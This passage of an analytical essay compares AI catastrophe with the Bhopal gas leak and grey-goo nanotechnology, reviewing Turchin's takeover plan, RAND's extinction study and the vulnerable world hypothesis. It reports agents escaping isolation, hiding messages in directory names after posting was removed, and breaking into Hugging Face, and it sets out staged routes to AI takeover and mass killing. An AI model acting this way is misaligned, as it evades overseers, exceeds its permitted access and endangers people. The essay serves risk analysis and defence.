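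Turchin's second step, the hardest, is for humanoid robots to operate machinery designed for people and build more robots. He calls chip factories "the main difficulty" and says the work might take around a year, but gives no calculation. TSMC broke ground on its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and began mass production there in late 2024, with suppliers who already knew how to make everything it needed. An AI might work faster, but Turchin's plan assumes that the AI is not vastly more intelligent than people.

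The robots would need time to multiply too. If an AI started with a million capable robots, their number would have to double ten times to reach a billion. That would take ten years if the number doubled every year, or one year if it doubled about every five weeks.

Turchin thinks the robotic economy would have to become about as large as the whole world's while staying hidden underground. A larger economy is harder to hide, and he admits that hiding this one could be difficult. The AI may not need all of this, though. Much of the world economy exists to feed, house and entertain eight billion people, and an AI planning to kill them would have no use for that part. If governments wanted robots anyway, as they do in *AI 2027*, the AI would also not have to hide the factories, only who really controlled them.

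Imported chips could also help the AI. A government could buy millions without arousing much suspicion, and if they lasted ten years, the AI would have that long after its attack to start making its own. But the attack would destroy many of the foreign suppliers whose machines and materials the AI might need. Other AIs might also have taken over other countries while it prepared, so it could face opponents as capable as itself.

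In the last step, the AI attacks the rest of the world with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drone swarms. Turchin's plan is more believable as a way to kill most people than to kill everyone, because any survivors would know which country had attacked them.

### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines whether an AI that tried to kill every human could succeed. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove it by studying nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate heating of the planet.

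They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and spread out for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are not enough warheads to contaminate all farmland with radiation. The war would be catastrophic, but some people would probably survive and could rebuild.

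The team could not determine whether a pathogen was likely to cause extinction, and could not rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI's main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves. It would have to find and kill them after the first outbreak, while the workers who kept its power and computers running were dying. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's judgement that the infrastructure AI currently relies on "would almost certainly shut down" in such a pandemic.

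The third case came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide would not heat the planet enough to kill everyone, but some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer's team calculated that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. They called this a true extinction threat, but said it was unclear how AI would help bring it about. An AI would have to arrange production on this scale and hide it from international monitoring.

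RAND concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it had extinction as a goal, gained control of the relevant physical systems, persuaded or deceived people while avoiding detection, and kept working without human maintenance. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps by accident.

Self-sufficiency matters here even for an AI that does not care about its own survival, because it has to last long enough to hunt down the survivors. The heating case may be a partial exception, because once enough gas was in the air, warming would continue even if the AI had stopped working. Survivors might still have time to find a remedy, though. Nanotechnology might help in all three cases, but RAND's analysis does not make it a requirement.

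The methods could also work together. According to the report, a disease would not have to be as lethal if nuclear weapons destroyed the places where survivors gathered, and a small remaining population would be more vulnerable to natural disasters. Turchin's plan relies on such a combination.

RAND thought extinction implausible in these cases unless someone intended it. That judgment does not cover Soares's argument that an AI could destroy humanity as a side effect of building on an enormous scale. Soares's scenario depends much more heavily than RAND's cases do on machines that can build copies of themselves without human help.

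The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce such risks, complained that the study gave no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to these three methods. It argued in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that people cannot predict a superintelligence's plan by thinking of methods themselves. This is true, but a reader fairly replied that the Observatory should have given a concrete example. Without one, nobody can check whether another method would avoid the obstacles RAND found.

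### Takeover that leaves people alive

The Observatory's better argument is that an AI could take control long before it was able to kill everyone. After German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, the Netherlands surrendered, though it had 9 million inhabitants. The deaths amounted to only

$$\frac{1{,}150}{9{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.013\%$$

of the population. An AI in control could bring about extinction later, by any method and at any pace, or never do so at all.

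The German occupation of the Netherlands is an imperfect comparison. Germany already had an army in the country, whereas an AI would have to build up its forces before anyone surrendered to it. The occupation also ended after five years because other countries defeated Germany, and an AI ruling the whole world would have no foreign enemies.

This kind of takeover largely avoids the self-sufficiency problem, because people would keep running the mines, power stations and chip factories. Human rulers have always depended on their subjects' labour, and that dependence has seldom been enough to bring them down. Lee thinks it could become possible for an AI to direct workers through wearable cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, but he doubts that people would put up with it. They could refuse to work or cut the power, so the AI would need some combination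 of force, rewards and deception to stop them from acting together. As robots took over more of the work, the threat of a strike would weaken.

A takeover does not have to involve a surrender either. Joseph Stalin became dictator of the Soviet Union partly by using his position in the Communist Party to promote loyal followers and by turning on allies he no longer needed. An AI might gain power in a similar way over many years, as people approved each new responsibility because the AI did its work well.

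Humans could lose control even if no AI planned it. Cotra divides the automation of an industry into three stages. At adequacy, machines can barely keep the industry going without people. At parity, removing the machines would slow the industry more than removing the people would. At supremacy, removing the people would increase output, because explaining things to them and waiting for their decisions would slow the work more than their help sped it up. Cotra expects every country to rely entirely on automated armed forces by the time AI production reaches supremacy. She thinks AI systems could then easily take over if they tried.

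People could stop this process for a long time, but any company or country that stopped alone might fall behind its competitors. People would also have to notice in time that they were losing control, which might be difficult if most of the changes were useful.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown, and would need access to real-world systems. Companies are trying to give their AI two of these, better planning and wider access, for ordinary commercial reasons. Axios also reports that some AI agents have recently acted maliciously on their own.

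Perhaps nobody will know exactly when AIs stop needing people. Cotra expects a period in which AIs do most of the research, robots do most of the physical work, and people still do a few jobs. It would be hard to tell how many of those people the AIs could not replace.

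## How AI catastrophes differ from chemical and nanotechnology accidents

AI catastrophes, chemical leaks and escapes of self-copying machines from a laboratory spread in different ways, and different people could cause them. People sometimes compare the danger from AI with the other two, and the disasters can overlap, because a hostile AI might use chemicals or molecular machines as weapons.

### Bhopal

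On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The tank held about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous liquid that gives off heat when it reacts with water. The liquid boiled, and within about two hours most of it had escaped as gas over the crowded neighbourhoods next to the plant. The operators had shut down the tank's refrigeration, and the tower for burning off escaping gas was out of service. At least 3,800 people died, most of them within days. Estimates that include later deaths run to 15,000 or more.

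The plant could release only the gas it had, and the gas became thinner as it spread. For a steady leak at ground level, the concentration directly downwind is roughly

$$C = \frac{Q}{\pi u \sigma_y \sigma_z}$$

where $Q$ is the amount released per second, $u$ is the wind speed, and $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_z$ measure how far the cloud has spread sideways and upwards. If the cloud becomes twice as wide and twice as tall, the concentration falls to a quarter. People in the next city were safe even though nobody had done anything to protect them.

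The ownership of the Bhopal plant was also clear. Union Carbide India ran it, and the American company Union Carbide owned just over half of that business. The parent company blamed sabotage by a worker, while Indian investigators blamed poor maintenance and design. The parent paid a $470 million settlement in 1989, and an Indian court convicted seven former managers of negligence in 2010. Many survivors thought this was far too little and too late. Still, a government that wants to prevent another Bhopal knows where the large tanks are, and can inspect them or limit how much they hold.

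### Grey goo and its limits

The number of self-copying machines would not be fixed. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Freitas (2000) made the first detailed estimate of how fast they could consume the living world. He assumed that a machine able to digest every kind of living matter would need at least 70 million atoms and could copy itself in about 100 seconds. If nothing else slowed the copying, one machine and its descendants could convert all life on Earth into more machines in about two hours.

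Self-replicating machines that drifted on the wind from a single starting point would need about a month to spread around the world, though an attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut this to 40 minutes. The machines might also run short of sulphur, because published designs contain far more of it than living things do, and waiting for enough could make copying take up to 41 times as long.

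Freitas found that waste heat sets a tighter limit. He estimated that all living matter weighs about $5 \times 10^{15}$ kilograms, and that machines of a foreseeable kind would give off about 100 million joules for every kilogram they built. Applying that figure to the whole mass gives $5 \times 10^{23}$ joules. The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, at a rate of

$$P = 4\pi R^2 \varepsilon \sigma T^4$$

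where $R$ is the Earth's radius, $T$ is its surface temperature, $\varepsilon$ describes how well the surface radiates and $\sigma$ is a physical constant. In his simplified model, a planet that is 4 °C warmer radiates about $10^{16}$ watts more. Getting rid of all the heat without warming the planet further would therefore take

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{23}}{10^{16}} = 5 \times 10^7\ \text{seconds}$$

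or about 20 months.

The heat given off by self-replicating nanomachines limits how fast they could work without obvious signs, but not how fast they could kill people. If they heated the planet to the boiling point of water, their last doubling would take only about 12 days. This estimate depends on how much energy they waste. Drexler thought that wasting a thousandth as much might be possible in theory, in which case the last doubling could take about 17 minutes without boiling the oceans, though nobody has a design that would do this.

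Freitas concluded that careful monitoring would reveal every attack he examined early enough for people to respond, but some of the margins are small. The airborne machines he considered would go from dimming sunlight by 1 percent, which existing instruments can detect, to blocking it completely in only three and a half hours. Better dust monitors might find them much sooner. He proposed cleaning the air by launching 88 kilograms of defensive nanorobots, carrying extremely fine nets, from each of a million sites.

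That defence requires people to have molecular nanotechnology already. Freitas imagined attackers and defenders with similar technology, whereas in Yudkowsky's scenario the AI has secretly invented nanotechnology and nobody else has it. People might still notice the heat or the dust, but they would have no nanorobots to send in response.

Freitas considered destructive self-replicating machines "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident", because they would need a long, deliberate design effort. He was more worried about an attacker building them on purpose. These machines could multiply quietly until there were enough of them, then stop copying and start destroying. Defenders have several advantages during the quiet phase. For instance, they can prepare overwhelming numbers in advance, and disabling a complicated machine usually takes less effort than building one. Once the destruction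 starts, only the advance preparation remains fully useful.

Drexler introduced the term "grey goo" in 1986 and came to regret it. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), he complained that the idea had distracted people from more serious issues, such as competition between countries. He and Chris Phoenix had just argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. A desktop factory has its machines bolted in place and depends on people for purified chemicals and power, so, like a car plant, it cannot escape and live in a forest. A machine that could do so would take extra work to build and would be worse at manufacturing.

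This is a good answer to fears of a laboratory accident, but someone could still build replicators as a weapon, and a weapon would not have to copy itself. *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing-list reply to Freitas, argues that the first military products of nanotechnology would be more like diamondoid fighter jets and mass-produced nuclear weapons, and that humanity would have to survive those before worrying about machines that consume the biosphere.

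One critic thinks grey goo is unlikely even if somebody tries to make it. The critic argues that a machine operating outdoors has to pick particular molecules out of a messy environment, which only flexible molecules like enzymes can do. Such flexible molecules need water, and at ordinary temperatures they shake so much that holding them on a rigid arm gains nothing. A machine with a diamond shell would also have trouble copying itself, because the chemicals that build diamond would destroy its enzymes. The critic concludes that a design that solved these problems would be more or less a bacterium with useless extra machinery.

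Commenters replied that the critic had tested only one change to biology at a time, and that combining changes might avoid the problems. CBN's experiments count against the broadest form of the critic's argument, because its tools place carbon without anything like an enzyme. But the tools work in a vacuum at 4 K, with clean surfaces and prepared molecules, conditions very different from those on a forest floor. Overall, the case against accidental grey goo is strong. The critic did not extend it to AI, and said that a superintelligence might well have other ways to kill most of humanity.

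### What is different about AI

An AI model is a file, so it is easy to copy. If a model takes up a terabyte, a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second can copy it in about 13 minutes, slightly less time than the replicator Drexler described in 1986 would take to copy itself. Copying the model to another continent is almost as easy as copying it to the next room.

A copy of an AI needs processors to run on, so an AI's spread depends on how many computers it can rent, steal or persuade people to provide. Those computers need electricity and repairs, so an AI that cannot supply these itself depends on people. People can switch off a data centre but not a cloud of gas. However, the gas disperses on its own, while a running AI can keep running for as long as somebody pays for the power.

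The larger difference is that an AI can respond to what people do. At Bhopal, a closed window or a wet cloth over the face gave some protection, and the gas did not change to get around it. A replicator might carry a few programmed responses, but somebody would have to think of them in advance. An AI agent pursuing a goal can detect that one method has stopped working and look for another. Engineers therefore cannot estimate the danger just by combining the failure rates of the individual safeguards. If three barriers each stop 90 percent of random faults and fail independently, one fault in a thousand gets through all three. An agent that can keep probing each barrier for its weakest point may get through far more often.

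### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents adapted in this way outside their test environment. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and was running them with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

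Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered in early July that the agents had been leaving messages for one another for some time, and took away their ability to post. The agents then created directories and used the directory names as messages. A few days later, they attacked Hugging Face.

At OpenAI's request, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research studied what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI started experiments on 8 July that launched tens of thousands of agents. METR (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though they should have had no contact with one another. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not know the attack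 was happening. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

The agents do not seem to have sought power. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the agents were trying to complete their hacking tests. METR thought they mainly aimed to find out how the test scored them. OpenAI also found evidence that its training had accidentally encouraged some of the behaviour. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings.

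The incident was far from a catastrophe. Nobody died, and the agents did not multiply by themselves, since OpenAI had launched them all. An internal prototype was mainly responsible, and OpenAI (2026) says it has since deactivated and encrypted it. The incident is good evidence that agents can cooperate and get around a countermeasure without being told to. It is much weaker evidence that they could survive a determined attempt to shut them down, because OpenAI controlled the computers they ran on.

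Like Union Carbide, OpenAI owned something dangerous and was responsible for containing it. But OpenAI also had to consider that its AI might look for a way out, a risk that the manager of a chemical plant does not normally face. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI itself concluded the intrusion was as much a failure of alignment (giving the AI the intended aims) as of security.

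### Who could cause each kind of disaster

A disaster like Bhopal requires a large stock of something poisonous, so the people most likely to cause one are those who run the plant where it is kept. A saboteur with access to the plant or an army that bombed it could also cause one, but in 1984 a hostile stranger with only a computer could not have.

Nobody can currently cause a disaster with molecular nanotechnology. The first group able to do so would probably be a government or a large company with a long research programme. People interviewed in 2015 by the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, thought such a programme was very unlikely to surprise close observers unless it was secret, like the Manhattan Project. But if desktop factories became common, a dangerous design might be as easy to distribute as any other file.

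Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, quoted and discussed in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023), holds that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at governing itself. Bostrom calls the present situation the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, countries cannot reliably solve shared problems, and people have many different motives. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

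Bostrom illustrates the idea by imagining that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make. Nobody knew beforehand that making them would be difficult. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in today's money, and only governments could afford anything like it. If physics had allowed a much cheaper method, the bomb would have been available to anyone who wanted to destroy a city.

A rough calculation shows why access matters so much. Suppose that one person in a million would cause a catastrophe if they could. If only 10,000 people have the skills, the expected number who are both willing and able is

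$$10{,}000 \times 10^{-6} = 0.01$$

so there is probably nobody. If AI gives the same ability to 100 million people, the expected number is 100. These figures are invented, and they assume that skilled people are no more or less dangerous than anybody else. But no one has become more malicious between the first case and the second. The only change is in how many people can act.

Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) applies this reasoning to artificial superintelligence (ASI). He argues that the basic danger is the power such systems would provide, whether people or the machines use it. A superintelligence that speeds up science might discover what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy way to kill most or all of humanity. His candidates, none of which requires a molecular assembler, include engineered viruses, easily made nuclear weapons and mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical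 microbes built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise.

Nielsen's main example of people who might use such a recipe is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. By the mid-1990s it had more than 10,000 recruits, some of them trained scientists. He quotes a historian's claim that police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens, partly because four million lethal doses kill four million people only if each person gets exactly one. Because a pathogen multiplies in its victims, it doesn't have the limits that chemical weapons share with the gas at Bhopal.

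AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen does not expect this to be enough. Others can adapt the same methods to build less restricted models, or retrain a freely available model to remove its safeguards. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that the retraining cost only a few hundred dollars. Nielsen also thinks much alignment work increases the danger, because it makes AI a better product and so speeds up its development.

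Nielsen thinks the best reply is that society has other defences. Governments can control laboratory equipment and check orders for dangerous DNA, and they will have AI to help them. He agrees that this will work for a while, but doubts that institutions can keep up with a sudden jump in what individuals can do. The outcome depends partly on whether a recipe for ruin exists, which he admits nobody knows. The uplift findings so far do not answer that question, because they concern much weaker models than the ones he has in mind.

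Nielsen argues that people who find a machine rebellion implausible should not conclude that they are safe, though he says explicitly that he is not dismissing rogue AI or claiming that misuse is the real problem. His argument is right, and it applies equally to people who find nanotechnology implausible. But he goes too far in saying that whether the AI gets out of control is not fundamental. Police can watch a cult, and a DNA company can refuse a suspicious customer, but neither measure would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because no human had asked for it. An AI with harmful aims could cause a catastrophe even if every human were harmless.

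Governments and AI companies could also cause an AI catastrophe. A government could use AI to build weapons or make its own rule permanent. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) could lose control of a model, fail to protect it from theft, or use it to take power.

### Mixed cases

Many plausible disasters would combine these mechanisms and actors. If somebody used an AI to help make a chemical weapon, the AI would affect who could make it and how well, but once released, the chemical would spread and thin out like any other gas. Limiting the supply of ingredients would still help. The same amount of AI help with a pathogen would be more dangerous, because the first infection could lead to millions more.

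An AI could also cause a chemical leak by attacking a plant's control system. AISI's Cooling Tower exercise simulates an attack of roughly this kind. Each leak would have the same natural limits as the one at Bhopal, but one attacker could cause leaks in many cities at once. This could happen even if the plants' operators had followed every rule that would have prevented an ordinary accident.

Misuse and loss of control can also be hard to separate. Some people define the most dangerous kind of AI as one that is highly capable, makes its own plans and understands how to gain power. But a person can supply the planning and the understanding, so a highly capable system with no ambitions could be enough for a catastrophe. Unlike an independent AI, such a partnership is limited by how many systems one person can direct, and the people involved have to communicate, which leaves evidence for investigators.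 A nanotechnology catastrophe could also depend on both an AI and people, for example if an AI designed a replicator and a government built it as a weapon.

### The 2008 Oxford survey

In July 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked people at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks to estimate the chance of various disasters before 2100. Their report, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, is useful here because it asked separately about nanotechnology weapons, nanotechnology accidents and superintelligent AI. The median answers were:

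| Cause | At least a million deaths | At least a billion deaths | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The participants thought nanotechnology weapons were ten times as likely as a nanotechnology accident to cause extinction, which fits what Freitas and Drexler had argued. They gave AI and nanotechnology weapons the same chance of causing extinction, but thought AI was less likely to kill at least a million people. They seem to have expected that an AI catastrophe of that size would often kill everyone.

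These numbers deserve very little weight as forecasts. The survey was informal, and people who attend a conference on global catastrophes are probably more worried about them than most experts are. The participants also answered long before modern language models existed. The categories overlap, so a participant could have counted a superintelligence killing everyone with molecular machines under AI, nanotechnology weapons or both. The survey therefore does not show how much of the danger from AI participants thought depended on nanotechnology. It also did not separate misuse of AI from loss of control.

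### The three kinds of disaster compared

The nanotechnology column below is entirely hypothetical because nobody has built a replicator of this kind. The AI column describes a severe catastrophe, far beyond anything that has happened so far.

| | Chemical accident | Nanotechnology accident | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What spreads | A poisonous substance | Self-copying machines | Software, and whatever weapons or machines it controls |
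| What limits its size | The stock at the site | Energy, materials and waste heat | Computers, electricity and access to the physical world |
| Effect of distance | Harm falls quickly | Delays the harm | Almost none for software |
| Response to countermeasures | None | Only what the designer built in | Can look for a way around them |
| How it could end | The substance disperses or breaks down | Food runs out, or defenders destroy the machines | People regain control or shut it down, if they can |
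| Role of plant operators | The usual cause | Could cause one only by building free-living replicators | Could give an AI unsafe control of a plant |
| Role of states | Could attack a plant | Could develop replicators as weapons | Could misuse AI or lose control of it |
| Role of frontier developers | None in particular | Could supply an AI that designs replicators | Could lose control of a model, misuse it or let someone steal it |
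| Role of small groups | Sabotage | Little, unless the technology becomes cheap | Misuse, especially with pathogens |
| Role of lone users | Sabotage by someone with access | Little, unless the technology becomes cheap | Misuse, if a capable model is easy to get |
| Role of the AI itself | Could attack a plant's controls | Could design and release replicators | Could pursue harmful aims that nobody gave it |
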